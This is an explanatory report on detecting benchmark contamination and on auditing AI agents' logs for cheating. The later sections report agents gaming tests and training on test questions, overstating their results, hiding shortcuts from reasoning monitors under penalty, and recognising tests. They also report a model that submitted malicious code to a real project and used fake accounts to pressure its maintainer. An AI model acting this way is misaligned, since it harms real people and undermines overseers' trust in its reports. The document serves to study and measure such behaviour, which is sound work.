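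Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the test misses questions that reached the model reworded, in a different format or one at a time. If the test does detect the file, that does not show how much seeing it raised the model's score.

Test authors can also plant evidence before they publish. *DyePack* proposes adding marked questions with randomly chosen target answers. In a simplified version, the author adds ten questions, each with four options, and picks one option at random as the "correct" answer. A model that never saw the file has a one in four chance of matching each answer, whatever its habits, so it would match all ten about one time in a million. The random choice fixes this probability exactly, so nobody has to estimate it, as they do with wrong answers planted to catch students who copy.

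### Original and reworded questions

Another approach is to compare a model's score on the published questions with its score on reworded versions. A model that memorised the wording should do better on the originals, but so will a clean model if the new versions are harder:

original score − reworded score = advantage from memory + difference in difficulty

Rewording a benchmark's questions can make them much harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed results from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage. Models with no planted contamination scored about 21 percentage points higher on the original questions, because rewording the endings made them harder. Without a control for this difference in difficulty, an investigator would have concluded that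 all of these models had already seen the answers.

Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap of a presumably clean model. They checked this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions produced a corrected gap of about 19 points, while training only on the benchmark's official practice questions produced a corrected gap of −1. The correction would hide some of the contamination if the comparison model had seen the benchmark too.

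Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, avoid this assumption by writing new, unpublished questions and two rewordings of each. No model can have memorised these, so any gap in scores between the new questions and their rewordings estimates the difference in difficulty. Rewording may not make the benchmark questions harder by exactly the same amount, so Opoku and Banahene allow for a mismatch of two percentage points.

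They tested five models on 200 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC. The gaps ranged from −4 points in a rerun that allowed longer answers to +4.5 points in the original run, and none met their standard for a sign of contamination.

A model that gets many questions right only in their original wording may not have memorised the answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail an original question but answer a reworded version correctly. Suppose a model gets 30 questions right only in the original wording and 25 right only in the new one. The 30 alone might suggest memorisation, but a 30–25 split is only 0.7 standard deviations from an even one.

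### Memory that survives rewording

Subtracting the difference in difficulty does not help if the model's advantage carries over to the reworded questions. To measure how much of it carries over, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 leaked GSM8K questions and compared the change in their scores with the change on 100 questions that had not leaked. They repeated the training four times for each model.

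| Version of the leaked questions | Average gain from the leak |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 points |
| Rewordings the model had never seen | 19 points |
| Difference, which is all the comparison can detect | 6 points |

About three-quarters of the gain carried over, with a wide uncertainty range of 50% to 113%. One model gained 18 points on the original wording and 21 on the rewordings, so comparing the two would have led to the wrong conclusion.

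The ARC rewordings were even less useful, because they changed the question but kept the answer options. A model that had memorised the right answers gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones. When the researchers also reworded the options, the gain fell to 24 points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, got the opposite result. They trained even smaller models from scratch on text that included up to thousands of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. With about 100 copies or more, the models scored very well on the original problems. But when the problems were reworded or given different numbers, the models did no better than clean models, which solved almost none.

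The difference may be due to the models' ability. Opoku and Banahene started with models that could already solve many arithmetic problems, and such models might recognise a familiar problem in new words, while a model that cannot do mathematics can only repeat what it has memorised. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways, such as the length of the solutions and the stage of training at which the leak occurred. If it is right, comparisons with reworded questions will be least likely to detect leaks in capable models, which are the ones people most want to test.

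Xiao and Cheng's main conclusion is that contamination rarely changes which model ranks higher. Rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But if most of the benefit of contamination survives rewording, both rankings could be wrong in the same way. The correlation between rankings on original and entirely new questions is better evidence, and it is still high at 0.972.

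### Finishing a question from its beginning

In a completion test, the investigator shows the model the first part of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites earlier research in which a Qwen2.5 model was shown the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word.

A successful completion is weak evidence if the ending is easy to guess. Anand tried the test with seven models on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. Half of these appeared after all the models had been trained, and most of the models could not have seen the other half either.

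| Share of the problem shown | Problems completed word for word |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 80% | 8.6% |

Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and sometimes that is all that remains after the first 80%. At a false-positive rate of about 8.6%, a model that had never seen the problems would still complete about 43 of 500. Some investigators also count completions that are similar to the real ending. This looser test flagged 2.1% of the problems even when the models saw only the first 60% of each one.

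Anand also asks other families of models to complete the same problems. If they can, the endings are probably predictable. Given the first 60% of each problem and judged by the looser standard for a match, one Qwen2.5 model completed 22.6% of MATH-500. Removing the problems that other families could also complete or nearly complete lowered this to 11.4%, and left at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family. This is good evidence that the Qwen2.5 model had memorised some of the problems, but if all the families had seen them, the correction also removes problems that were memorised.

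Completion tests can also miss contamination. Two models in the study showed almost no recall, although they were developed from Qwen2.5 models that the test flags heavily. They may have lost the exact wording during further training but kept some of the benefit. Anand says only that this is consistent with a false negative, because nobody measured whether these models' scores were still inflated.

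### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Researchers often give a model old news to test whether it can predict stock prices. If its training data includes later reports, the model may have memorized how the prices moved. This is called lookahead bias, and it makes a model look like a skilled forecaster, just as inside information does for a trader.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, designed a test for it and applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose training data ends in December 2023. They first asked the model whether a company's stock went up or down on a given date, and told it to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. They gave it no news. Their measure of recall is the probability that the model assigns to answering either "up" or "down":

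recall = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, for instance, the photography company Kodak announced a large government loan, and its stock rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up".

The researchers then gave the model 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock. They fitted the formula

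next-day return = a × forecast + b × recall + c × forecast × recall

after accounting for each company's average return and for movements of the whole market. If c is positive, the forecasts are more informative where recall is strong. The estimates of a and c were 0.141 and 0.162 percentage points. So a forecast of "good" instead of "neutral" went with a return 0.14 points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when recall was complete.

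A placebo test repeated the analysis on news from 2024, whose outcomes the model could not have memorised. The table gives the t-statistics.

| What predicts the return | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the headline | 12.18 | 6.47 |
| Recalled direction, with no headline | 3.53 | About 0 |
| Extra value of the forecast when recall is strong (c) | 3.64 | 1.06 |

The second row is convincing evidence of memory. The model's answers predicted returns even though it had no news to reason from, but only on the half of the data where recall was stronger.

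The third row is less convincing than it looks because recall is strongest for famous events, which may also move prices more. If good news raises a stock by 3% when everyone is paying attention and by 1% otherwise, even a forecast made without recalling the outcome will seem more valuable where recall is strong. The placebo cannot exclude this explanation. Recall in 2024 was never above 0.0001, and with so little variation the test had almost no power to find a positive c, whatever its cause. A better test would check whether the forecasts for 2024 were also more informative for the most widely reported news.

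Memory was not the main reason the forecasts worked. A one-step better forecast was associated with a return 0.44 points higher in 2024, compared with 0.21 points higher in the earlier period.

Gao and colleagues also asked the model to predict companies' capital spending two quarters ahead from transcripts of their calls with investors. The forecasts were again more informative where recall was strong, with a t-statistic of 2.01, compared with 1.35 for the placebo. The evidence is weaker than for stock returns, and the placebo has the same defect.

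### What a negative result is worth

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ask how much contamination a test could find. Suppose the test gives every question a score, such as how probable the model finds its text. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. For a test of m questions with 5% false positives and 80% power,

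smallest detectable share of seen questions ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

If e is zero, seen and unseen questions look the same and no number of questions will help. Shihab and colleagues estimated e by training a small model on four copies of each leaked question, in several forms. Putting their estimates into the formula gives the following:

| What the model saw | e | Smallest detectable share, 200 questions | Smallest detectable share, 1,000 questions |
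|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 17% | 8% |
| Reworded question | 0.70 | 25% | 11% |
| Question with its words scrambled | 0.44 | 40% | 18% |
| Answer only | About 0 | None | None |

A benchmark of 200 questions could therefore have 20 exact copies in the training data and probably pass. These values of e apply to one small model and one benchmark. For any other model or benchmark, an investigator would have to estimate them again, using questions that the model is known to have seen or not seen. Outsiders usually have no such questions for a commercial model.

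The formula also overestimates the power of small tests. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of items in nine experiments, the actual power was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. Simulating the whole test in advance worked much better.

Power determines how far a negative result should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio for contamination after a negative result is

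(1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Opoku and Banahene calculate that their standard would detect a ten-point advantage on GSM8K only 5% of the time, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%. A negative result is therefore about 0.95 times as likely when the model has such an advantage as when it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of the advantage should still think there is a 49% chance after a negative result. If the standard detected the advantage 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result would lower the chance from 50% to 5%.

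The audit's power is low mostly because of the control. Without the control, the audit would detect a ten-point gap 96% of the time, but the researchers could not tell whether the gap came from memory or from harder rewordings. They had only 60 new arithmetic questions to estimate the difference in difficulty. Raising the power to 58% would take 200 new questions and 800 from the benchmark.

### Held-back questions and questions about the future

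Benchmark authors can make this inference much easier by keeping some questions secret from the start. Suppose they write 1,000 questions and publish a random half. The two halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so nobody has to estimate how rewording would change the difficulty. If a later model gets 78% of the published questions right and 70% of the secret ones, the z-score for the difference is about 2.9. The comparison requires only right and wrong answers, and it also includes any benefit from having seen the published questions that would have survived rewording.

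If a benchmark is already public, researchers can write a twin, a new set of questions that resembles the original as closely as possible. GSM1k is a twin of GSM8K, matched on how many people solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, while others scored almost the same. A twin is less reliable than a random half, because its questions might still be slightly harder. Braun suggests checking whether someone who sees only the text can tell which set a question comes from. Questions written after the model's training often fail this check, because their topics and style differ from the original's.

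Tests that look inside a model still need a good comparison. Braun looked for signs of familiarity in models' internal activity and got one apparently significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. The p-value rose to 0.0745 when he included the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the two sets of questions.

Held-back questions stop being secret if the benchmark's creators publish them or if a company keeps the questions that testers send to its model. They also reveal only leaks of the published questions. If the model has read the case reports behind a medical benchmark, it will do equally well on the published and held-back questions. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that a secret test set closes only one of the routes they describe.

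Questions about the future avoid most of these problems, because no training data can contain the outcome of an event that has not happened. The investigator records the model's forecasts and waits. But it can take a long time to collect enough outcomes, especially if many of the questions depend on the same few events.

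## What can the record of an AI agent's work show about cheating?

An AI agent cheats, as the term is used here, when it raises its score without doing the intended work. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. In a programming task, an agent might tamper with the tests, search for hidden answers, or submit a program that returns the expected outputs without computing them.

The final score rarely reveals cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful exploit looks like an honest pass, and an abandoned exploit looks like an honest failure. A pass may not mean the work is right, either. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a fix that ignored the reported problem would get full marks. An honest agent with a wrong fix could also pass such tests.

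A log shows how the agent got its score. It can contain every command, every edited file and every result the agent read, so an investigator can see an attempt to cheat whether or not it worked.

### Three audits

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of AI model and agent software on 20 long programming projects, five times each. An AI judge read the log, submitted files and test results of every run, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1 based on what the code and commands did, not what the agent claimed. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the tests, and 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

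Of the 1,300 runs, 179 reached the lower threshold and 132 the higher one. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The software around the model also matters. In a separate analysis, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failed runs with one agent program and 24% with another.

None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. But the audit finds only exploits that leave traces in the log or set off a defence, so an exploit that got past the defences was also more likely to get past the judge. Another 20 exploits that got past both would not have changed the audit's result.

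*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 2,912 runs by 14 models. It counted an attempt only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves showed its purpose. Stated reasoning could support a finding but was never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted finding.

Cole and colleagues found 38 runs with an attempt to cheat and left out 11 borderline cases. Ten of the 38 involved reusing worked examples, which they consider the least clear-cut kind. Eight attempts earned some reward. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 percentage points.

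*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) audited 119 runs that other researchers had recorded. Most came from PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. An AI judge voted three times on whether each relevant action broke a rule quoted from the task or from a short list of general rules.

| Audit | Runs | What counts | Who judged | Runs flagged |
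|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 1,300 | A deliberate bypass in the submitted work | AI judge, one pass | 132 (10.2%) |
| Cole and colleagues | 2,912 | An action whose purpose is clear from the commands | AI reviewers, then people for each counted finding | 38 (1.3%) |
| Shi and colleagues, PostTrainBench only | 91 | An action that breaks a quoted rule | AI judge, majority of three votes | 23 (25%) |

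These percentages do not show that agents cheat more on one benchmark than another, because the models, tasks and definitions all differ. Rates also varied widely by task within PostTrainBench, where the judge flagged 10 of 14 runs on one task and none of 15 on another.

The models also cheated at different rates and in different ways. On the tasks where any agent cheated, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8. In 22 of their 24 instances, they wrote training data from test questions. GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.3 and 0.1 instances per run, and in three of their four instances they repeated the same training with different random numbers and kept the best result. Four instances are too few to establish a pattern for the GPT models, but 22 of 24 is stronger evidence of one for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

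### How often are the AI judges wrong?

The hand checks in OWE-Bench protect honest agents, but they cover only findings that the AI reviewers raised. To estimate how many cheats the reviewers missed, people would have to read a random sample of the other runs. Even if they read 300 and found no cheating, up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 29, could still involve it, compared with the 38 already found.

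Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many exploits their judge missed. They add that later readings could shift the rates by single-digit percentage points, which would be a large change for a rate of 10%.

Shi and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with independent ones from PostTrainBench's own auditors, who had ruled on 90 of the 91 runs. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors considered cheating. It missed the other because the script that produced that run's training data was not in the log. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

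The judge also flagged 13 other runs. The auditors had looked for only two kinds of cheating, training on test questions and using a forbidden model, so these 13 may have involved other kinds. If all 13 were honest, the judge's false-positive rate was about one in six. On a benchmark where 1% of runs involve cheating, only about 5% of the runs flagged by a judge with that rate would involve cheating.

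A judge's consistency is easier to measure than its accuracy. Shi and colleagues give a run with k instances of cheating a score of 1 / (1 + k), so a clean run gets 1 and a run with one instance gets 0.5. When the same judge read 40 records twice, the two scores differed by 0.09 on average. About seven of the 40 runs changing between clean and one instance would produce that difference. The judge could make the same mistake twice, so even perfect agreement would not have proved it right.

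Some researchers tell an AI judge what base rate to expect. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes a two-stage audit in which simple rules flag suspicious runs and an AI judge reviews them. The judge's instructions include the sentence "Most candidates are false positives." This should reduce false accusations, but it will also make the judge dismiss more real cases, and it helps only if most flagged runs really are false positives.

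Desai and colleagues and Cole and colleagues both told agents to cheat in order to find weaknesses in the benchmarks they were building. Researchers might get better estimates by testing the judges on those runs, but agents that cheat on instruction may be more blatant than others, which would make the judges seem more accurate than they are.

### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes discuss taking a shortcut. Such a statement is strong evidence of cheating when the model's actions match it, but finding no such statement is much weaker evidence of honesty.

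Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

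If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

The figures also show how strongly an explanation that mentions no shortcut counts against cheating. If honest agents never mention taking a shortcut, a cheat is 0.112 times as likely as an honest agent to give such an explanation at the start of training, and 0.364 times as likely at the end. The explanation would therefore reduce the odds of cheating about ninefold at first, but less than threefold after training.

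In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

An agent's account of its work can also be wrong without any cheating. Shi and colleagues compared agents' claims with logged results in two sets of experiments. Only 16% of the claimed improvements in one set and 29% in the other beat the best result so far. In the second set, the share was about the same (31%) for experiments on which the agent gave no verdict.

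### Rerunning an agent with one fact changed

Researchers can restart an AI agent from a chosen point in its log and change what it knows. This is very similar to dealing a poker player the same hand again with different cards in his opponent's hand, which nobody could do with Mike Postle.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had given it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating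 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it stop.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers made such a summary when the model was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator answered the model's commands, so the model could not reach the real internet.

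With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When also given a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, so the model was evidently taking the summary into account. This makes its failure to respond to the other 16 edits more meaningful. The attack did not depend on the model believing that the maintainer was simulated, at least at that stage.

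Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but they describe their evidence for this as indirect. The experiment also began when an attack was already under way, and a model that learned the same facts before forming a plan might have acted differently.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Interviews alone would therefore have misled an investigator about what these agents would do.

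### Complete logs and incomplete searches

Unlike a stock trader's record, an agent's log can include everything the agent read during a run. In principle, this makes it easier to test whether the agent's choices depended on information it should not have used. The log does not include what the agent learned in training, which may have included the answers.

In practice, somebody has to find the relevant part of the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth.

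Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked a whole set of transcripts again, but the result still depends on how often Claude misses an incident.

### Old models as a baseline

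Chess investigators compare a player's moves with what the player's rating predicts. An investigator could similarly compare an AI model with its predecessor, but models can improve much faster than people. In OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%.

Assuming the two averages are independent, they differ by about five standard deviations, which is around Regan's threshold for convicting a chess player on statistics alone. The difference here mostly reflects a better model, since the cheating that reviewers identified gained no model more than 0.13 points. Cheating they missed could have gained more, but the improvement is not evidence of it.

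Even a model's own earlier scores can be a poor baseline if the conditions differ. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for an aircraft design task instead of four. Its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. An investigator who overlooked the change in instructions might have suspected the model of getting help, or of underperforming earlier.

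These studies measured changes in honest performance and did not test whether investigators would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Still, they imply that a sudden jump in an AI agent's results is weak evidence of cheating. A fairer baseline would be the same version of the model, with the same tasks and instructions but without the suspected source of help.

### Copies of one model

On one OWE-Bench task, Gemini 4 Argon used the same kind of forbidden shortcut in seven of its eight runs. Those seven were most of its 11 attempts at forbidden shortcuts on the whole benchmark. If the 11 attempts had been scattered at random over its 208 runs, the chance of seven or more landing on the same task would have been about one in 45 million.

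Seven of the eight runs used the same trick, and a shared tendency is enough to explain this because they were separate runs of one model. The same pattern among eight people would look like collusion. Shi and colleagues found that models also differ in working style, such as whether they state a hypothesis before testing it. Across six such traits, the choice of model explained a median of 43% of the variation between runs, compared with 7% for the task. Randomly shuffled model names would have explained about 16%, so the effect of the model is real but smaller than the 43% suggests.

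Copies of one model can therefore fail a test for hidden coordination without communicating. A better test would give one copy a private fact and check whether another copy's actions change. If investigators can rerun the work, they could change only that fact. This proposal is an inference from how such tests work, and none of the three audits tried it.

Shared tendencies also reduce the amount of evidence in a large number of runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, then n runs contain about as much information as

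n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, this is about 20. The 0.05 is invented, since none of these studies estimated the correlation for cheating, but the formula shows why 1,000 runs of one model may reveal less about AI agents in general than 1,000 people would reveal about people.

The loss disappears if the question is only how often one model cheats on one particular task. Separate runs can then be treated as independent, and 1,000 runs would give a precise answer.

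The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Cole and colleagues found that scores varied far more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. A model's 208 runs therefore provide little more information about its average performance than 26 observations would, one for each task. A more precise estimate would require more tasks, because repeating the same ones would add little.

### Agents that notice the test

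People often behave better when they think somebody is watching, as sumo wrestlers seemed to do during media coverage of match-rigging. Some AI models suspect that researchers are testing them, which makes a clean record harder to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that researchers were testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the improvement means that the newer models behave better or that they are better at recognising tests.

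The record can also overstate how badly a model would behave on the real internet, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would avoid there. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

The researchers measured how often models expressed these suspicions but did not switch the suspicions on and off to see how behaviour changed, so the effect on behaviour is still partly an inference. The measurements also depend partly on the models' stated reasoning. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the share of runs in which it suspected a test is unknown.
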